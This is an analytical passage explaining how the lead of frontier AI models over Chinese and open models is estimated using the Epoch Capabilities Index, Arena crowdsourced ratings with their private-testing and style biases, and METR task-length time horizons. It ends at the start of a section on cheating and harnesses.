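Much of the apparent fall in the Chinese lag, from eight months to six between April and June, probably comes from hacking skills and a change in the benchmark suite. The July assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak domains, and added a new hacking benchmark. CAISI reported scores for both DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 on eight benchmarks, and the two Chinese models were within about 2 points of each other on seven. On the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hacking puzzles, compared with DeepSeek's estimated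 32%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI comes from the same family of models but works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho and colleagues made this choice because many benchmarks have published average scores but no task-by-task results. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The new term, α_b, is the benchmark's slope. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small improvement in a model can then raise its benchmark score a lot. If the tasks range from very easy to very hard, the score rises gradually.

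Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is an earlier version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
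| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

How much a gap in ECI points changes the odds therefore depends on the benchmark, whereas a given gap on CAISI's scale always changes them by the same factor. The average gap of 8 points between closed and open models roughly doubles the odds on WeirdML (e to the power 0.08 × 8 is 1.9), but multiplies them by more than five on ARC-AGI.

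Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, a method called least squares. This makes some benchmarks more influential than others without anyone setting weights by hand. For a model that scores around 50%, changing the capability estimate by one ECI point shifts the predicted score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML, so the fit follows the ARC-AGI result more closely. For a model that scores 98% on ARC-AGI, the same change shifts the predicted score by less than half a percentage point, so ARC-AGI has almost no influence on that model's capability estimate.

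For scaling01, this is a major reason to prefer the ECI to Artificial Analysis's index. The advantage is limited, because choosing which benchmarks to include also weights them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make it count roughly twice. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Ho and colleagues tested how well a single number per model could explain its benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25, 71%. That's good for such a simple method, though the unexplained variation could reflect developers' different strengths. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded the work, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper, but the code is public.

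Epoch AI now fits the equation with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. The method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores closer to 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable it is.

### Why a model's score changes between editions

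Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, since only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling both and halving the slopes would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a point is, and someone has to fix both by convention, as with degrees Celsius.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the ECI, which has no maximum score, Epoch AI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. One original unit equals about 24 ECI points, so the frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year becomes about 13 points a year.

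Recalculating the index can change a model's score even if nobody has tested the model again. The table compares the scores published alongside Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the open–closed gap to those published in May 2026.

| Model | October 2025 edition | May 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 139.6 | 142.2 |
| o3 | 144.2 | 147.3 |
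| Grok 4 | 145.8 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) | 150 (fixed) |

The three models in the middle all moved closer to GPT-5. Some of the change may be because Epoch AI scored different reasoning settings of the same model separately in October (the table shows o3's highest) but gave each model one score in May.

Because of these revisions, gaps from different editions of the index can't be compared directly. In October 2025, Epoch AI described the average 7-point gap between open and closed models as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. By the May edition, those two models were less than 3 points apart. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points in that edition, but this doesn't show that it had grown by a point since October, because the value of a point had changed.

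The gap on a single date can change even more. According to the October edition, the best open model at the end of that month was DeepSeek-R1, 10.4 points behind GPT-5. The May edition puts the same two models 7.8 points apart. It also scores a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 145.8, which reduces the gap for the end of October to about 4 points. Epoch AI had warned at the time that the gap probably looked too large, because several new open models didn't yet have enough results for a score. Historical gaps should therefore come from a single edition, preferably the latest.

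### Epoch AI's estimates of the lag

| Follower and leader | Period | Average lag | When the follower counts as having caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, best models | January 2023–October 2025 | 3.5 months | The difference is not statistically significant |
| Open models, closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months | The open model scores higher in at least 5% of refits |
| Chinese models, US models | From 2023 | 7 months | The scores are within 1 point |

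Epoch AI's October 2025 headline rounded open models' 3.5-month lag down to three months. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later estimate of four months is no evidence that open models have fallen further behind. Epoch AI has not updated its general estimate since May. Its October 2026 estimate uses a separate index for cyber skills.

Epoch AI notes that Chinese models and open models are now largely the same models, yet the average lag is seven months for one group and about half that for the other. One reason for the difference is the rule in the last column. A one-point tolerance is stricter than a test of statistical significance, because the uncertainty in an ECI score is usually several points.

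American open models also account for some of the difference. In 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so the lag of open models briefly fell to almost nothing. This didn't shorten the Chinese lag, because Llama is American. The Chinese average also includes the long wait of 14 months before a Chinese model matched GPT-4 in May 2024.

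All these estimates rely mainly on public benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that developers tune open models more heavily for these benchmarks than closed ones. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is larger than estimated.

Differences between the leading American developers were smaller. When Ho and colleagues published their index in late 2025, the scores of the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, spanned about 0.2 of the original units. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months.

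### Kimi K3 on two indices

scaling01's estimates of Kimi K3's lag are much shorter on Artificial Analysis's index than on the ECI.

| Estimator | Artificial Analysis | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest model above | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Interpolation | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Nearest model below | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

Changing the index makes a bigger difference here than changing the estimator. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both less than two months old. Kimi K3 was strong at coding and agent tasks, which make up most of that index. But on FrontierMath, which counts towards the ECI, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

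Before Epoch AI had released any results for Kimi K3, scaling01 predicted its ECI from its score on Artificial Analysis's index. The two indices are closely related across earlier models, and a model with Kimi K3's score would typically have an ECI of about 158.3. That would have put Kimi K3 level with GPT-5.5, which was then less than three months old. Kimi K3's ECI was 155.5 when calculated from actual benchmark results. The shortfall could be chance, since 155.5 is within the prediction's wide margin of error (154.5 to 162.0), but it is also what one would expect from a model that is better at coding than at mathematics.

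The indices also lead to different forecasts. If the trends on Artificial Analysis's index continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, but scaling01's trend lines for the two countries on the ECI never cross.

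## What does a gap in crowdsourced ratings show?

Composite indices combine tests that have right answers, but much of what people ask AI models for, such as a polite email or an explanation of a tax form, has no single right answer. The operators of the Arena leaderboard therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

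A user types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The user then votes for one answer or declares a tie. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had used 9.2 million votes to rate 427 models.

### From votes to ratings

The simplest score would be the share of comparisons a model wins, but a mediocre model could then do well by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that voters prefer model A to model B with probability

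P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the logistic curve again, with the rival's rating in place of a task's difficulty.

| Rating difference | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 39 | 55.6% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

As in CAISI's fit, a computer finds the ratings that make the recorded results most probable, so two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never matched against each other. People often call these Elo ratings, after the chess system that the site first used, but an Elo rating changes after every game, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once.

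*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) points out that crowdsourced ratings are reliable only if the recorded comparisons are an unbiased sample, a chain of comparisons links every pair of models, and preferences are consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The last condition can fail when models have different strengths. Voters might prefer A to B for its code and B to C for its prose, but still prefer C to A.

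### The 2.7% gap

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, by 39 points, which implies that voters would choose Claude's answer in 55.6% of comparisons between the two.

Stanford HAI's 2.7% is those 39 points divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. But Arena's scale, like the ECI, has no natural zero, so Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any predicted vote. The same 39-point gap would then be 39 divided by 464, or 8.4%. If Arena added 1,000 instead, it would be 1.6%.

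The size of a percentage lead also depends slightly on the denominator. Stanford HAI reports closed models' lead over open ones as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% a few pages later. Both figures come from the same 49-point gap, apparently divided by the leader's rating to get 3.3% and by the follower's to get 3.4%.

Win rates are a better way to read Stanford HAI's historical comparisons:

| Date | Leader and follower | Gap in points | Reported percentage | Implied win rate |
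|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Closed (GPT-4), open (Vicuna-13B) | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | Closed, open (Llama 3.1 405B) | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | US (o1), China (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | US (Claude Opus 4.6), China (Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview) | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| March 2026 | Closed (Claude Opus 4.6), open (GLM-5) | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

The win rates support Stanford HAI's view that voters now see much less difference between these models than they did in 2023. But the 2.7% gap doesn't mean that the Chinese model is 97.3% as good, because the rating scale's zero is arbitrary.

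### The same gap in months

To convert the March gap into a backward-looking lag, we need the date an American model first passed 1,464 points. BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* (2026), a second-hand list of Arena ratings from early that year, gives xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking 1,477 points and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 1,489. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Grok joined the leaderboard on 17 November 2025, Gemini a day later, and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview on 15 February 2026. Dola-Seed was therefore three months behind when it joined and about four months behind in March.

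By late November 2026 the leaders had changed. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives these ratings and margins of error:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 ± 10 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 ± 5 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,512 ± 8 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 ± 6 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 |
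| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1,488 ± 4 |

Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, was again 39 points behind the leader, but the lag in months was now much longer. The first American model above 1,488 was Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the leaderboard on 6 February, so Kimi K3 was 9.7 months behind. The top rating had risen by only 24 points since that date, so a 39-point gap represented more months of progress than it had in March.

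A difference of a few rating points could change even this estimate. On Arena's November list, Gemini 3 Pro is two places below Kimi K3, and its rating is at most 4 points lower. If Gemini had ranked just above Kimi, the lag would start in November 2025 and last 12.4 months. Kimi K3's margin of error is also 4 points, so the votes aren't precise enough to show which lag is right.

### What voters reward

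A 56% win rate doesn't show whether one model is slightly better at everything or much better at a few things. Suppose that 80% of prompts are so easy that both models answer them well and voters choose at random. If the stronger model wins 78% of the votes on the remaining prompts, its overall win rate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 78% = 55.6%

These imaginary models would be 39 points apart overall, the same gap as between Claude and Dola-Seed, but 220 points apart on the hard prompts. People who only write emails would hardly notice the difference, while people with hard problems would notice it all the time.

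In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, a ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the most expertise. Arena reports that it separates models more sharply. The gap also varies by subject. About a third of all votes concern software and IT, and among those the two leading models were 1 point apart in November 2026, compared with 7 overall.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary conversations that it turns into comparisons partway through. These conversations contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, so ratings from April and June come from slightly different tests.

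Arena's ranking of models can differ greatly from rankings based on tests with right answers. CAISI placed GPT-5.5 261 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which means about 4.5 times the odds of solving a given task. On Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 was still seventh in November 2026, while GPT-5.5 wasn't in the top 15. Voters also put the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o (101st) above two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 (108th) and GPT-5 (113th), in their high reasoning settings. This is probably because voters like models that converse well and rarely ask questions that only the newer models can answer, not because OpenAI's newer models got worse.

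Voters may also prefer a wrong answer, especially if they asked because they didn't know the right one. In 2026 Arena added a separate measure of factual accuracy, which extracts checkable claims from the answers and verifies them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

Different voters can rank the same models differently. In March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, for third place on Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a rival ranking based on human preferences. Arena's voters put the two models 71 places apart in November.

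### Correcting for style

People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, even when the content is no better. A developer could therefore gain rating points by training its model to write more and use more headings. Arena's correction, called style control, adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry equation:

ln(odds that A beats B) = (R_A − R_B)/174 + γ(z_A − z_B)

Here z measures a feature of an answer, such as its length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and each feature has its own term. The number 174 converts rating points into log-odds. The computer estimates γ, the feature's effect on votes, together with the ratings. If voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, γ accounts for the extra wins, and the model that writes longer answers doesn't get a higher rating for them.

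Stanford HAI used ratings with style control, so formatting shouldn't explain much of the 39-point gap. But some answers are longer because they are more helpful, and the correction doesn't reliably separate these from padded ones. It also doesn't remove the effect of charm or flattery, unless someone finds a way to measure them and adds a term to the equation.

Since May 2026, Arena has treated two other biases in the same way, by including a term for each in the fit. In comparisons made from ordinary conversations, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

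### Private testing before Llama 4

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, see the results privately and then decide what to release. To study how this affects the ratings, Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the private models, they collected another 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity.

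"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 model variants that Meta tested privately on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to few users.

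Testing many variants raises the best score even if the variants are identical, because each score includes random error. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard deviation (the typical size of its random error) of 0.5/√n. For 1,000 votes, this is 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points with 1,000 votes and about 6 with 3,000.

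A developer that tests several copies and publishes only the best score will usually publish a lucky one. For normally distributed errors, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true value:

| Identical copies tested | Average luck of the best, in standard deviations | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
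| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

An inflation of 22 points is more than half the gap between the American and Chinese leaders in either March or November 2026.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

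LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the scores of the identical copies are within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two scores benefits from ordinary random error.

LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and LMArena says the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table above.

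The operators also argue that developers gain mainly by finding a better model, which is what a benchmark should help them do. Suppose the true ratings of Meta's 27 variants had a standard deviation of 15 points, and random error had a standard deviation of 11. The combined standard deviation would be 18.6, and the highest-rated variant would score about 37 points above the mean. On average, 24 of those points would be a real advantage and 13 would be luck. But the 24 points measure only how much Arena's voters prefer the variant, which may be no better at mathematics or programming.

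New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. If a model keeps the 1,000 votes from its private test and then collects 9,000 more, an initial inflation of 22 points falls to about 2. Private testing therefore distorts ratings more on launch day, when the press is most interested, than after a model has been on the leaderboard for months.

### Access to Arena's data

Frequent testing also gives developers more examples of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It disputes the paper's count for open models, partly because one of the figures excludes open-weight models such as Llama.

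Singh and colleagues tested whether this data is useful by varying how much of it they used to train a model. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts based on Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That would be a gain of about 200 rating points. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Even a far smaller gain would matter, because the leading developers are only 10 or 20 points apart. If closed developers have learned more from Arena's data than open ones, the rating gap exaggerates the closed developers' lead on other work.

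### What Arena changed

The Llama 4 release showed a more direct way to raise a rating. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version, which ranked 260th in November 2026, below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

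Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. Developers that offer early access on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

But under Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test multiple variants and withdraw them, and Arena still reports those results only to the developer. This is the practice that Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. They recommended publishing the results of every private test and limiting how many variants a developer can test, for instance to three at a time. The preliminary label shows readers that a score may be inflated, but not how many variants the developer tested.

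### How few votes can change the order

Arena gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. A model's worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose margins of error reach above the bottom of its own. In November, the margin of the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, went down to 1,517. The margins of Gemini 4 Argon (1,525), Gemini 4 Neon (1,520) and Muse Wonder (1,518) reached above that, so Gemini 4 Carbon could have been anywhere from first to fourth.

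Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,255 votes. If its opponents were equally strong, deleting one of its wins would lower its rating by about 0.08 points, so deleting about 86 wins would erase its 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon. Those wins make up fewer than one in every 100,000 votes on the site. Adding about 86 dishonest votes against it would have the same effect.

A dishonest voter first has to recognise the model, for example by asking who made it. Arena discards votes when it detects that an answer has revealed a model's identity, and since September 2025 it has also removed the votes of users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters should catch crude attempts at manipulation, but a group that recognised a model by its writing style and voted normally the rest of the time would be harder to detect.

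The 39-point gap between the American and Chinese leaders is much harder to manipulate than the contest over which company can claim first place, which a few dozen votes can decide. Kimi K3 has 45,000 votes and would need more than 5,000 extra wins to reach a rating of 1,527.

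## How is a lead measured by the length of tasks agents can do?

Arena's voters judge single answers, but developers also sell their models as agents that finish whole tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing agents by how long their tasks would take a person. The paper comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

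### From timed people to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

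METR then runs each agent about six times on every task, scores the results automatically and fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log₂H − log₂t))

Here t is the task's length, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve CAISI uses, with the logarithm of the time humans take in place of estimated difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two.

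If β is 0.69, each doubling of a task's length halves the model's odds of success. An imaginary model with a horizon of 16 hours would then perform as follows:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is 4 hours.

These percentages are averages over tasks that take a person equally long, but such tasks can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

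### The appeal of human time

Like a composite index, the time tasks take humans can be used to compare models that no single benchmark could cover, such as GPT-2 from 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put three sets of tasks on this one scale. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the scale a "common currency" in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR's estimates are about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

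The scale also has a true zero, unlike Arena ratings and the ECI, so one model's horizon can meaningfully be described as twice another's.

### From horizons to months

The horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially, so METR describes their progress by a doubling time. If the leader's horizon is H_L and the follower's is H_F, then

lag = log₂(H_L/H_F) × doubling time

The logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the two models. A leader with four times the follower's horizon is two doublings ahead, which is eight months if horizons double every four months. METR's doubling times describe frontier models, so the result estimates how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level.

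Two models with known release dates make a simple test. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and GPT-5 at 214. The two are 1.83 doublings apart. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 164 days later. The formula's answer depends on which of METR's doubling times we use:

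| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 163 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 240 days |
| 2019 | 196 days | 360 days |

The first row is almost exactly right, but both models are among the data behind all three trends, so this isn't independent confirmation. The next advance at the frontier, Claude Opus 4.5, fits much worse. It was released 109 days after GPT-5, and METR put it at 320 minutes, 0.58 doublings above GPT-5. That difference converts to 51 days with the 89-day doubling time and 114 days with the 196-day one. Individual releases scatter widely around the trend, and a lead usually depends on only one or two of them.

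The measured lead also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a gap of 1.30 doublings. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Combining horizons from one suite with a doubling time from the other gives a lag that neither suite supports.

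Equal ratios may also not represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The formula converts both into the same number of months, so it will tend to exaggerate a follower's lag when the follower's horizon is a few minutes and the leader's is about half an hour.

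### METR's results for Chinese and open-weight models

In its early evaluations, METR matched Chinese models with older American ones. It judged the autonomous capabilities of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, to be comparable to those of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier. It found DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, only marginally better. In June 2025, after testing more DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to frontier models from late 2024.

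The strongest Chinese model that METR tested that year was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time. METR estimated its time horizon on the original suite at just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 255 days before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, which gives a lag of 8.4 months.

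The formula alone gives a shorter lag. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, the leader, GPT-5, was about 1.3 doublings ahead. At the original suite's doubling time since 2024, that is 142 days, or 4.7 months. But the formula estimates how long before the leader's release the frontier was at the follower's level, so it underestimates the lag unless the leader's age is added. GPT-5 was 91 days old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, which brings the lag to 7.7 months.

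These figures are now old. The LessWrong user louismegatron points out that Time Horizon 1.1 contains no Chinese model, and METR's log of additions shows that none was added between Kimi K2 Thinking and May 2026. Testing an open-weight model takes extra work, because METR first has to find a company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks. METR also skips some leading models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were still missing from the chart in September 2026. It warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

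louismegatron thinks the Chinese deficit in METR's older data is cheap to overcome by running the follower twice. If a model succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A model that succeeds 29% of the time would therefore reach 50% with a second attempt. On this calculation, two runs were enough for Chinese models to match their American rivals in most of the pairs that louismegatron compared. One exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level.

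METR's results for GPT-5 show why this is too optimistic. If a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, its success rate is 50%. A second attempt raises the rate to 58%, while the formula for independent attempts predicts 75%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy with an automatic test but much harder in most jobs.

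Gaps between American developers can be about as large as the one METR found for DeepSeek. tdko, another LessWrong user, reports that METR gave the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of 39 minutes, when OpenAI's o3 had about 90 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about 80. METR's figure for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is about 40 minutes, so on this measure Google was six months behind OpenAI.

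### A lead at 50% and a lead at 80%

Success half the time isn't enough for a user who needs dependable work. Marcus objects to the 50% horizon for this reason in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and notes that the 80% version of METR's chart looks much less dramatic.

In the logistic formula, a model's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon divided by 2 to the power 1.39/β. If the leader and the follower have the same β, both horizons shrink by the same factor, so the lead in doublings is the same at 80% as at 50%. If the leader has a lower β, meaning its success falls off more gradually with task length than the follower's, its lead is smaller at 80%.

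Figures from inside OpenAI show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. Each horizon in the table below comes from a logistic curve drawn through that month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at its middle length on the logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
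| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

If the March agents belonged to a follower and the October agents to a leader, the leader would be 1.4 doublings ahead in task length at a 50% success rate and 0.4 doublings ahead at 80%.

The 80% horizons are rough because they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks it was based on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The mix of tasks may have changed as well, since researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work.

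Naam puts Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes, but this doesn't show that OpenAI was ahead, because each company measured its own agents on its own employees' tasks and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Horizons on tidy test tasks and on real work differ so much that an analyst should never compare the leader's horizon on one with the follower's on the other.

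### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and harder ones that it usually fails. METR has few tasks that the best models of 2026 usually fail. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite, but METR has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The estimated length of the tasks it can do is 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings. Lee reports that METR's own staff have warned against putting much trust in the latest estimates, because they are so noisy.

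In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at a doubling time of four months, which is longer than most estimates of the whole lead. Even if a follower's horizon were known to be exactly four hours, its lag behind Mythos Preview could be from 4 to 15 months.

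METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. This ceiling mainly affects the 50% horizon. Marcus points out that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure the 80% horizon, which Naam puts at about four hours for Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon is therefore better for comparing the best models on the existing tasks.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR doubled the number of long tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But timing each new one takes a skilled person a day or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

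### Cheating and the choice of harness

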